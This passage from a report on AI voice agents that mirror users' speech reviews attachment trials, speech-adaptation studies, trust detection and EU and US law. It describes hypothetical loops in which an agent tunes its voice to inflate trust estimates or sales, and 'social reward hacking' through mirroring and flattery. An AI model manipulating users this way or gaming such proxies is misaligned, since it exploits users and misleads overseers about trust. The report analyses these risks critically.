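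None of this shows that mirroring is harmless. Experiments with fixed voices would miss any effect of an agent's responsiveness, and so would the human experiments on similar speech rates and requests for help.

The permission experiment would be easy to adapt. A mirroring agent and a static one could read the same requests aloud to people about to install a real app, who would answer by speaking. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 people for each agent. They should also keep the three levels of intrusiveness. Mirroring would be less worrying if it only made people more willing to share their fitness goals than if it also made them more willing to give away their medical history for ten years.

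## Attachment and adaptation in longer use

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, but many people talk to the same agent every day. In the largest trial of daily use, people who spoke with ChatGPT were slightly less dependent on it at the end than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent using it. The heaviest users were more dependent in every group. The trial didn't test mirroring, and nobody appears to have tested it over several weeks. Users also change their speech when they talk to machines, which makes it harder to judge their trust from their voices.

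### A month of daily conversations

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) reports that this feature, Advanced Voice Mode, prompted the company's first study of its users' emotional well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that OpenAI then ran with the MIT Media Lab.

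The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a formal, "neutral" voice, or with an expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations ("What are you most grateful for?"), impersonal ones ("How did historical events shape technology?") or conversations on any topic they chose. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

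Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as losing sleep over it or lying about it. The dependence questions included whether people always needed the chatbot to be available, which is close to attachment as defined in the first section. The table shows differences in points at the end of the month, adjusted for earlier scores, age, gender and time spent. The last column shows the effect of one standard deviation more daily use.

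| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | – | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The benefits of voice are statistically significant but small. Dependence scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, so the engaging voice's advantage over text was about 0.15 standard deviations. For loneliness, the advantage was about 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the adjusted figures would miss any attachment that formed in the first few days.

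Adjusting for time spent creates a bigger problem, because a voice could make people dependent by keeping them talking, and a comparison at equal times leaves that out. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, although the researchers had to estimate the time for text. The trial's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with free choice of topic.

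Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the study didn't assign them to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in both loneliness and social contact over the month could have been seasonal.

Among heavy users, the neutral voice had the worst outcomes. As daily use rose, its users reported less contact with people (p = 0.003) and more problematic use (p = 0.002) than users of text. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that ignores a user's need for support may do harm. That is a reasonable guess, and it gives reason to doubt that making an agent colder automatically makes it safer.

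### What the engaging voice did

The trial comes close to testing mirroring because the researchers told the engaging voice to "reflect the user's emotions when it feels right" and the neutral one to keep the same tone whatever the user felt. But the engaging voice was also told to be delightful and captivating and to express feelings openly, while the neutral one was told to be formal, efficient and distant. Any difference in their effects could come from any of these instructions.

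The chatbot's words also differed between the two voices. Software classified 43% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. People made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked for advice more often with the neutral one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of tone from those of content.

The engaging voice may not have mirrored users. The researchers checked that it sounded happier than the neutral voice but don't report whether its pitch, loudness or pace followed the user's. A voice that stays cheerful while the user is miserable is expressive but doesn't mirror the user. Even if mirroring caused the whole difference between the two voices, the effect would be small, at about 0.04 points of dependence on a five-point scale, in favour of the engaging voice.

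Fang and colleagues noticed mirroring only in text. When people typed, the chatbot disclosed about as much "personal" information as they did, but the match was looser in speech. The researchers suggest that this might explain why text users were more dependent. People who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were also more dependent at the end (p < 0.02), but they reported both at about the same time, so either could have influenced the other.

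The researchers randomly gave each voice user a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. In an exploratory analysis, people whose voice was of the opposite gender ended the month lonelier (by 0.17 points) and more dependent (by 0.16) than the rest. These differences are larger than those between voice and text, and they do not fit the idea that people bond most with voices like their own. But the researchers examined many personal characteristics, so this result could be due to chance and needs to be replicated before designers act on it.

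To isolate the effect of mirroring, a trial would need agents that gave the same kinds of answers in the same voice, with only one following the user's delivery. About 330 people per agent, as in this trial, would be enough to detect an effect as large as the engaging voice's advantage over text. Researchers should also report results without adjusting for time spent, since extra time may be part of the effect.

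### Reliance in ordinary use

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. In 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, were three to ten times as common in speech as in text. The difference probably reflects who chooses to speak and what they want to talk about, rather than an effect of voice itself, because when the trial assigned people to speech or text at random, the text conversations were more emotional.

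The same data cover two voice modes. In Standard Voice Mode, the model received only a transcript and couldn't hear tone. Advanced Voice Mode worked directly with audio and could have mirrored its users. Emotional signs were slightly more common in the standard mode. Users had chosen their mode and the advanced one was new, so the comparison is weak evidence about the modes' effects, but it shows that emotional use doesn't require an agent that can hear a user's tone.

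Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, most showed a given sign of emotional use in under 1% of their conversations, while a handful showed it in more than half. Over three months, these signs became rarer or stayed level for most heavy users but increased for a small group. A study that averages over all users could miss harm to this small group.

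A later paper on the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), examined whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. After a month of personal conversations, preference for people had fallen by 10.3% and preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among participants who chose their own topics, and negligible among those given impersonal topics. Yet people in the personal conversations scored lower on emotional dependence than those with free choice, which suggests that preferring an AI for certain conversations is different from depending on it.

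A month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add, in varying amounts, to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait. The researchers measured attachment mainly by how sad people felt when their conversations ended. This sadness grew by about two percentage points a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking AI, even as people felt less connected and less understood.

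Attachment peaked when the AI was moderately rather than maximally relationship-seeking. The experiment concerned the AI's overall manner of relating to the user and did not directly test vocal mirroring. But mirroring also comes in degrees, so a trial that compared only full mirroring with none could miss an effect that is strongest at an intermediate level.

Psychologists disagree about what to call these bonds. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence falls short of true attachment or a distinct addiction. However, Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their AI companion's personality. This grief fits this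 report's looser definition of attachment, and it suggests that removing mirroring from a companion might distress some users.

### Developers' figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have conversations that indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The estimate dates from October 2025, when OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had cut undesirable responses to distressed users by 65–80%. The estimate covers ChatGPT users in general, so it can't show whether voice makes attachment more likely.

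OpenAI's most recent figures for voice come from its July 2026 system card for GPT-Live, which gives scores for "emotional reliance". OpenAI introduced a test of this kind for GPT-5 in 2025. It checks whether the model's replies break the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence, but it doesn't measure how attached users are.

On difficult prompts taken from real voice conversations, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for Advanced Voice Mode. This was the only one of six categories in which the new model scored lower, though OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant. On artificial prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI had picked prompts that the older models handled imperfectly, which should have made the new model look better. The drop on real prompts is therefore a little more worrying than its size suggests.

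Neither test could detect harm from mirroring. For the real conversations, OpenAI transcribed the users' audio before generating replies, so the model apparently never heard their tone. An agent could get a perfect score by telling a lonely user to call a friend, even if its voice mirrored the user's. To learn whether the voice matters, OpenAI would have to follow users over time and compare the effects of different kinds of delivery. It has published no such comparison for GPT-Live.

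### How users adapt to machines

*Speech Rate Adjustments in Conversations With an Amazon Alexa Socialbot* (2021) describes 35 students who chatted with an Alexa program about films, books and animals for about twelve minutes. The program's pace varied from turn to turn, but it didn't mirror the students.

The researchers report that students spoke more slowly to Alexa than in a test sentence they had recorded beforehand. Nearly all the slowing happened in the laboratory, where the average fell from 4.17 to 2.93 syllables per second. Among students who took part at home, it fell from 3.13 to 3.07. People often slow down for listeners they think may misunderstand, but the laboratory group may have been speaking carefully because experimenters were listening. The test sentence was also a set phrase, while replies in the conversation required thought, which slows speech.

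Students also sped up after Alexa sped up and slowed down after it slowed down. The published coefficient is 5.61, but this probably has a misplaced decimal point. It would mean that a student sped up by more than five syllables per second for each one that Alexa added, which is implausible. A second analysis of part of the data gives 0.57, and the coefficient for gender differs between the two analyses by a similar factor. If the true value is about 0.56, students followed a little over half of each change in Alexa's pace.

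If students were matching Alexa's pace, the effect would be strong, but that pace depended on what Alexa was saying. Students may have been responding to the content instead, since a quick greeting may invite a quick answer and a long question about a book a hesitant one. Varying the pace of identical sentences would remove this explanation. Students who rated Alexa more highly didn't follow it more closely, contrary to what accommodation theory predicts, though 35 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

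Suppose the figure of 0.56 is right and the agent mirrors as well. A user and an agent both normally speak at 4 syllables per second. The user gets tired and slows by 0.2, and the agent matches this. The user follows 0.56 of the agent's change and slows by a further 0.11, which the agent matches too, and so on. If the total slowdown is D, then

D = 0.2 + 0.56 × D, so D = 0.2 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.45

The two voices settle at about 3.55 syllables per second, more than twice as far from normal as tiredness alone would have taken the user's speech. If the agent enlarged the user's changes by more than about 1.8 times, the changes would grow with each round until they reached some limit. The Slovak advisers described earlier enlarged small changes by more than that. None of the mirroring experiments reports checking for such a spiral, which designers of an agent meant to calm people would have good reason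 to prevent.

In *Three's a Crowd?*, Raveh, Siegert and colleagues (2019) looked for slower convergence towards Alexa's speech. Twenty-seven German speakers used Alexa to make appointments and answer quiz questions, sometimes alone and sometimes with another person. Alexa couldn't adapt its voice to theirs, so the researchers could measure the speakers' adaptation separately.

In 35% of the 108 conversations with Alexa, the speaker was counted as converging on pitch, loudness or articulation rate, and in none on all three. The 35% figure can't show whether people converged towards Alexa in general, because the researchers counted a feature as converging only if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for that feature. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of scores are that high whatever the average is, so if the three features were unrelated, about 41% of conversations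 would have at least one such score.

Raveh and colleagues also conclude that people converged less when someone else was in the room. Of the cases of convergence, 58% came from conversations with Alexa alone and 42% from conversations with another person present. There were only around 40 cases, so the split could easily be due to chance. The paper is also inconsistent on sex differences, reporting slightly more convergence by women in its results but less in its conclusion. It is best read as a reason to study group use, since many people share a speaker in a kitchen or living room.

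### Children and the alien

The recordings of groups talking to an animated alien, mentioned in the first two sections, come from 30 sessions with adults and 10 with families. Neither the adults nor the families matched the alien from turn to turn. Mehlman and colleagues point out that the alien only asked questions and the humans only answered, so the lack of matching may be due to this difference in roles or to the alien not being human.

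By one measure, the speech of the children, aged 8 to 14, became more like the alien character's. Mehlman and colleagues compared the first five turns with the last five using Whisper, a speech recognition model that turns each recording into a list of numbers. The children's numbers moved closer to the alien's (p ≈ 0.03), while those of their parents and the adult groups didn't. The researchers suggest that the children were more absorbed and formed a stronger bond with the character.

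Whisper's numbers mainly reflect what people say, so the children may have been using more of the alien's words rather than copying its tone of voice. Their pitch did not converge significantly with the alien's, and the gap in loudness grew. Each session also lasted only 8 to 12 minutes, so the result covers change within one conversation, not what happens when a child talks to an agent every day.

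Other evidence suggests that children do adjust their voices towards a machine's in some settings. Mehlman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children's loudness moved towards a digital agent's, and the pitch of some children who played with the robot Sammy followed the robot's. The alien hinted at sinister plans, which may have discouraged children from sounding like it. Nobody has shown that children who converge towards an agent trust it more or find it harder to stop using it.

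### Detecting trust from speech

If people's voices change with their trust, software might be able to estimate trust without asking them. Elkins and Derrick (2013) tested this in *The Sound of Trust* by having an on-screen agent interview people. Those who trusted the agent less tended to speak at a higher pitch, but mainly early in the interview. Stress also raises pitch, so the measure may have detected nervousness about being interviewed.

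Trust-UBA, the collection of recordings mentioned in the section on advice, had a better design for this purpose. One assistant had a high score and another a low one, and each also answered questions well or badly to match its score. The researchers' software identified which assistant a person was using from their speech alone with up to 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The software did better than chance, but it may have recognized something other than trust. People who keep hearing wrong answers become annoyed or amused, which may change how they speak. Researchers could separate the effect of trust from these reactions by recording people who know the assistant's score but have heard none of its answers.

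Software with an accuracy of 76% would also make many mistakes in ordinary use. Suppose 80% of an airline's callers trust its agent, and the software classifies callers in both groups correctly 76% of the time. Of every 1,000 callers, it would correctly label 152 of the 200 who distrust the agent, but it would also wrongly label as distrustful 192 of the 800 who trust the agent. More than half of the callers it labelled distrustful would therefore trust the agent.

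### Adjusting a voice until trust rises

A company could combine trust detection with mirroring in a feedback loop. The agent would estimate a caller's trust from her voice, change its delivery slightly, perhaps by following her loudness more closely, and estimate her trust again. It would keep the change if the estimate had risen and try another if not. After enough rounds, the agent would find the voice that each caller seemed to trust most, without anyone having chosen it.

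Nobody appears to have shown such a loop working. Researchers have built agents that mirror and software that estimates trust. But the loop also needs mirroring to affect trust reliably, and the advice games give little reason to think it does.

The loop also has a flaw, because if callers follow the agent's voice, the agent can change its measurement of their trust without changing the trust itself. Suppose the software treats lower pitch as a sign of trust. The agent lowers its pitch from 220 Hz to 209 Hz, a caller lowers hers from 210 Hz to 204 Hz in response, and her estimated trust rises. The agent would learn to speak in a lower voice, and the company's records would show growing trust among callers whose opinion of the agent hadn't changed.

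The estimates would probably be too noisy for the agent to learn much within a single call, but noise matters less across many callers. If a new delivery raised the share of callers who trusted the agent from 50% to 53%, software with 76% accuracy would record a rise of only about 1.6 points. Detecting that would take about 16,000 calls with each version of the voice, which a large company could collect quickly.

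A company that cared about sales could count how many callers accepted an offer instead of measuring trust. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 53% would take only about 4,400 calls per version of the voice, and callers couldn't distort the count by copying the agent's vocal pitch. This feedback loop needs no new technology, and it would favor whichever voice sold most, whether or not callers trusted it.

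If people rate a mirroring voice slightly higher, training on their ratings could have a similar effect without anyone designing a loop. Phang and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for AI that exploits human social cues, and give mirroring and flattery as examples. A model could also come to mirror more if mirroring kept people talking longer, as the engaging voice did in the trial, and developers favoured versions that did this.

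The same tools could also serve callers. An agent that detected distrust could explain its answer or offer to transfer the call. An agent that detected great confidence could warn the caller when its answer was uncertain, which would improve the caller's calibration. A fair test of either kind of loop would include bad advice. If the loop made callers more likely to follow the agent's advice, and by the same amount whether the advice was good or bad, it would have made them more compliant but no better informed.

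## Arguments and laws on limiting or disclosing vocal mirroring

A company whose voice agent mirrors callers without telling them may be manipulating them, especially if it does so to sell something. This is hard to prove, because experiments haven't reliably shown that mirroring raises trust, and some people may find it easier to follow an agent that speaks at their pace. Most relevant laws require an agent to identify itself as AI but seldom limit how its voice adapts after that, though the European Union regulates software that infers emotions and China forbids companion services from making users dependent.

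### The manipulation argument

The argument for limiting or disclosing vocal mirroring is that callers don't notice the agent matching their voices, and the matching makes them trust it more although its answers are no more accurate. On this view, the company chose the technique for its own benefit, usually to sell more or to keep people talking, so it is steering people by a means they can't examine towards an end they might reject. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions, which would include this kind of mirroring.

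In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) argues more broadly that AI characters people may soon meet through smart glasses could try to influence someone, detect the reaction, change tactics and try again until they succeed. The sales loop in the previous section would work this way. Simple mirroring lacks this feedback, because an agent that follows the percentage rule copies the caller's voice whether or not this affects her.

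Rosenberg would ban these loops, along with agents taking on a user's vocal qualities and speech patterns. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Rosenberg accepts that matching a person's speech rhythm and intonation might help tutors and assistants, and asks for strict regulation instead of a ban. These positions are hard to reconcile, since rhythm and intonation are speech patterns. The chapter's evidence comes from rapport between people and from computer-generated faces that include some of the viewer's own features, so it doesn't show that a mirroring voice persuades anyone.

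### Innocent mirroring

Some research supports the claim that mirroring escapes notice. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of avatars that encourage sustainable shopping, cites earlier research in which mimicry made a virtual agent more persuasive without users noticing the mimicry. Zhang and colleagues argue that people are worse at spotting manipulation through voice than through layout, because they can't inspect a tone of voice as they can a misleading button and tend to treat speech as ordinary social contact. In the Mandarin experiment, the voices often influenced participants who hadn't detected the manipulation.

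An influence isn't manipulative just because it goes unnoticed. People also match each other's voices without noticing, and few would say that a friend who lowers her voice to match theirs is manipulating them.

A closer comparison is a salesman who was trained to match his customers' speaking pace. Many people would think this slightly dishonest, though few would want to outlaw it. The friend's matching seems innocent largely because she isn't trying to sell anything. The company's agent differs from the salesman mainly in scale. It can mirror every caller in the same way, and the company can compare thousands of calls and keep whichever setting sells most.

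Speech-to-speech models complicate this because they may learn to mirror from recordings without anyone intending it. At that stage, the company has no more purpose in mirroring than the friend does. But if the company later keeps the mirroring because it raises sales, it can no longer call it an accident.

The airline caller can hear that the agent is speaking quickly, but she doesn't know that it is doing so because she is. This makes mirroring different from an image that flashes on a screen too briefly for anyone to see, and the difference affects how European law applies.

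### Uncertain effects

Mirroring doesn't make an agent's answers more accurate, but it may not raise trust either. The advice games gave conflicting results on trust, so defenders of mirroring can reasonably argue that it shouldn't be condemned for an effect it may not have.

That defence works better for mirroring in general than for any particular company. A business that tests mirroring on its own callers will tend to keep it only if sales rise. Suppose 100 companies try it, and it raises sales at 20 of them, lowers sales by the same amount at another 20 and makes no difference at the rest. The average effect is zero, but if the companies' tests are accurate, only the 20 where sales rose will keep it, so the mirroring agents people meet will be the ones that raise sales.

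Mirroring could also make some callers' trust match the agent's accuracy more closely and other callers' trust match it less, as the first section explained. Telling callers how often the agent is right would help both groups.

### Older, disabled and second-language users

Companies may also have their agents match callers' speech to help the callers. Someone who speaks slowly in a second language probably wants slow answers, and an older person who has trouble following fast speech may too. If mirroring helps these people understand what they are agreeing to, a general ban would harm some of the users it was meant to protect.

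Mirroring under the percentage rule would not help them, because the agent responds only when callers depart from their own usual pace. A man who always speaks his second language at 3 syllables per second has a baseline of 3, so an agent that normally speaks at 5 would keep speaking at 5. To help him, it would have to copy his actual pace, as the English version of Levitan and colleagues' avatar did.

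The way people speak is also an unreliable guide to what they can follow. Someone who stammers may understand fast speech and find a slow reply condescending. Parkinson's disease often makes a person's voice quieter, and an agent that matched that volume would be harder to hear. None of the experiments described earlier tested whether mirroring helps older, disabled or second-language users follow what an agent says. In the closest one, a robot taught children foreign words, and moving its pitch towards theirs made no significant difference.

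An agent that slows down on request offers much of the benefit of mirroring without the secrecy. Some people won't ask, because they are embarrassed or don't know that they can. When a user speaks slowly, the agent could ask, "Would you like me to speak more slowly?" This uses the same measurement as mirroring but lets the user decide.

### Whether disclosure weakens persuasion

Telling callers about the mirroring would answer part of the manipulation argument, because the mirroring would no longer be hidden, but it might still influence them. *Whale You Go Green?* recommends that companies disclose an agent's sponsor and goals, get consent for personalized persuasion, and make it easy to decline. The study didn't test whether these safeguards work. Nobody appears to have tested whether users trust an agent less when they are told it is matching their voices.

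Research on other kinds of disclosure has produced mixed results. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues report that telling customers at the start of a sales call that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. The study covered more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. The drop came from revealing that the caller was a machine, not from revealing how it persuaded. People were also less used to talking to AI in 2019, so the same notice might put off fewer of them now.

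Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested whether disclosing a default weakens its influence. People completed hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life care on forms with one option already selected, and telling them about this default did little to reduce its effect. The finding may not apply to vocal mirroring, because a default saves people effort even when they know about it, while a matching voice does not.

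The mimicry research mentioned earlier suggests a stronger effect, since people thought worse of a mimic when they noticed the mimicry. But people probably notice clumsy mimicry most often, and the clumsiness itself could have lowered their ratings. A company that announced its mirroring might even gain trust if callers took it as a sign that the designers had thought about their comfort.

People seem to resent learning late that a voice is AI. In a pilot survey of 61 people, described in *New research reveals Australians' concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (Nickels, 2026), many felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised that a voice they had heard was AI. The survey covered voices in the media and doesn't represent Australians in general. Still, it gives companies a self-interested reason to disclose early.

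A direct test would need four groups, using either a mirroring agent or a static one, with or without a notice such as "My voice adapts to yours." Suppose that, without the notice, mirroring raises acceptance of an offer from 50% to 60%. Researchers would need about 780 people in each group to have a good chance of showing that the notice removes this effect entirely, and about 3,100 in each to show that it halves the effect.

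### Four possible rules

Legislators could ban mirroring where mistakes have serious consequences or users are vulnerable, such as in sales, requests for consent and companions for children. A ban is easiest to justify for requests for consent, because they are short. Reading out a request for someone's medical history takes less than a minute, so requiring the agent to do it in its normal voice would have almost no downside.

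Sales are harder to separate from service. The airline's agent might mirror a caller while it fixes her booking and then offer her a better seat. Even if it had to stop mirroring at that point, she would already have formed an impression of it. A ban covering the whole call would be simpler, but she would lose any benefit of the agent matching her pace. The case for a ban in children's companions rests on caution, since nobody has studied how months of mirroring affect a child. Children are probably less able to recognise the technique, and a companion can use it for many hours.

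A cap would limit how far the agent's voice could move. The caps Gálvez and colleagues used to keep the voice natural might be a weak safeguard, because the effects they estimated came from much smaller shifts. A cap low enough to exclude those shifts would effectively ban mirroring. It might be more useful to forbid an agent to change its voice by a larger percentage than the user does. That would allow ordinary matching but not the exaggerated shifts of the Slovak advisers. Any cap should exempt changes the user requests, or it would prevent an agent from slowing down enough for someone who needs slower speech.

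A switch for vocal mirroring would let users decide for themselves. But few people change default settings, especially when they are in a hurry, so the default matters more than the switch. If mirroring is off by default, people who find it helpful can turn it on and nobody receives it unknowingly. The main obstacle is that developers of speech-to-speech models may have no reliable way to turn mirroring off.

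Disclosure is the cheapest of the four rules to follow, but the notice "I am an AI" doesn't disclose the mirroring or its purpose. A fuller notice might be "I adjust my voice to yours, and I may offer you paid extras." Callers may stop listening if they hear such notices too often. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call this problem "banner blindness" and advise companies to avoid it.

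On present evidence, requiring a fixed voice for consent requests and having mirroring off by default seem the easiest rules to justify, because they would do little harm if mirroring turned out to have no effect. A general ban is harder to defend while its benefits and drawbacks are both so uncertain. With any rule, regulators would need a way to test whether an agent was following it.

### Where the law stands

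The table describes the position of an agent that has already told the user it is AI.

| Law | Main requirement | Does it still reach mirroring? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | No manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm | Yes, but only in serious cases |
| EU rules on emotion recognition | Tell people that the system is operating; further duties from December 2027 | Only if the agent infers emotions or intentions |
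| EU duty to disclose AI | Tell people they are dealing with AI | No |
| California and Maine bot-disclosure laws | Don't pass a bot off as a person in certain dealings | No |
| California and New York companion laws | AI notices and procedures for users at risk of suicide | No |
| Utah law on mental health chatbots | Limits on advertising to users | Possibly, during an advertisement |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No unfair or deceptive business practices | Possibly, if it misleads or injures consumers |
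| China's rules on humanlike AI | No emotional manipulation or induced dependence | Possibly, for companions but not customer service |

### The European ban on manipulation

One ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Significant harm must also be reasonably likely, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

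The ban on subliminal techniques fits mirroring poorly, since callers can hear the agent's pace even if they don't know the reason for it. A company that used mirroring to push people into decisions would come closer to purposeful manipulation. If a model had learned to mirror during training without anyone knowing, neither description would clearly apply.

The requirement of harm excludes most everyday cases. Persuading an airline passenger to pay $30 for a better seat is unlikely to count as significant harm, but persuading people in financial trouble to take out loans they can't repay might. A regulator would also have to show that mirroring had distorted people's behaviour, which would be difficult because experiments have produced mixed results. The best evidence might come from the lender's own tests, if they showed that more callers accepted the loan when the AI mirrored their voices.

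Disclosing that an agent is AI doesn't exempt it from this ban. The European Commission states that meeting the Act's disclosure duties doesn't make a system lawful in other respects. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* puts the formal start of enforcement in August 2026.

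### Pitch, pace and emotion recognition

A mirroring agent has to measure the user's voice, and the AI Act treats some uses of such measurements more strictly than others. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list voice among the behavioural characteristics that can yield biometric data. The Act, unlike EU data protection law, doesn't require biometric data to be capable of identifying anyone. Measurements of a caller's pitch and pace therefore probably count as biometric data, but that alone doesn't make the agent high-risk, because the classification depends on how the company uses the data.

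The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data to identify or infer a person's emotions or intentions. In the Commission's draft, detecting a raised voice or a whisper doesn't count as emotion recognition, but using it to infer an emotion does. One of the draft's examples is call-centre software that analyses tone, pitch and volume to judge whether customers are satisfied, or to pass angry ones to a human. This counts even if the software can't identify the customer.

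An agent that gets louder by a fixed percentage when the caller does therefore seems to fall outside the definition, because copying volume requires no judgement about what the caller feels. An agent that infers from a raised voice that the caller is angry and replies calmly falls inside it, so the rules apply more readily to complementary adaptation than to mirroring, even though a calm reply may be kinder. This fits the Commission's main concerns, which are that emotion recognition is intrusive and unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. If the rules were meant to prevent hidden persuasion, it would be odd for them to apply less readily to mirroring.

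Speech-to-speech models are harder to classify, because they can respond to an unhappy tone without labelling it "sad". The definition depends on the system's purpose. A company that advertises its agent's sensitivity to users' feelings would struggle to argue that inferring emotions wasn't part of that purpose, while one whose general-purpose agent happened to sound gentler with unhappy callers would have a better argument. The Commission takes a similar approach to AI companions in its draft. They aren't automatically high-risk, but may become so if their makers intend them to read emotions from voice or video calls.

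The emotion-recognition rules come into force in stages. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. But a company only has to reveal that the system is operating, not why. A caller might be told that software is analysing her emotions but not that the agent's voice will change in response.

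The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A school's tutoring agent wouldn't be allowed to infer from a pupil's voice that she was frustrated, but it could apparently copy how fast she speaks.

Mirroring could also involve biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. An agent might guess a caller's gender from his pitch so that it could compare him with an average man. The duty to inform people covers systems that sort them by age or gender, even when the Act doesn't class the systems as high-risk. An exception covers features that are a minor part of another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. That exception would be hard to rely on here, because an agent can use the caller's own earlier speech as a baseline without guessing his gender.

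These boundaries may still change. The Commission opened a consultation on its draft on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

### The European duty to disclose AI

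Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. For phone calls, the European Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start and says a distinctive tone alone is not enough. One notice will usually do, but reminders are likely to be needed where people may form attachments, as with AI companions, or where a misunderstanding could have serious consequences, as with financial advice or complaints.

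Providers can skip the notice only if there is almost no doubt that the user would know they are talking to an AI, which is harder to claim when the voice sounds human. Even then, the agent must answer if the user asks what it is.

The Commission says that one purpose of this duty is to help people calibrate their trust. Knowing that a voice is artificial may help with that, but listeners could still be unaware that the voice is adapting to them. An agent that says "This is an AI-powered assistant" and then mirrors the user throughout the conversation appears to comply. Under the guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks, such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should also reveal whom they are acting for. The other party can then know whose interests the agent serves, though not how it tries to advance them.

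European consumer law may also require disclosure. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that AI can be an essential characteristic of a service such as a companion app, in which case the seller must disclose it before the customer signs up. A regulator could try to extend this to a voice that adapts to its user, but the guidelines don't do so, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act.

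### The United States

American bot-disclosure laws mostly address bots that could pass as human. California's law, in force since 2019, forbids using an online bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot they might reasonably mistake for a person. An agent that clearly identifies itself as AI satisfies both laws, even if it then closely copies the user's voice.

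New York and California have laws on companion chatbots that require more, but neither restricts how a companion's voice may adapt. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. It exempts customer-service bots and some voice assistants. Both laws require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

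Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to regulating mirroring. It forbids providers from using a person's input to customize how they present an advertisement to that person. A chatbot that read an advertisement aloud at a pace copied from the user might break this rule. But legislators were probably thinking of what users say, and it is unclear whether the sound of a voice counts as input.

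The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Failing to disclose mirroring might be deceptive, but the Commission would have to show that consumers would care. It would have a stronger case if a company promised that its agent spoke to every customer in the same way, or if the agent denied mirroring when a caller asked about it.

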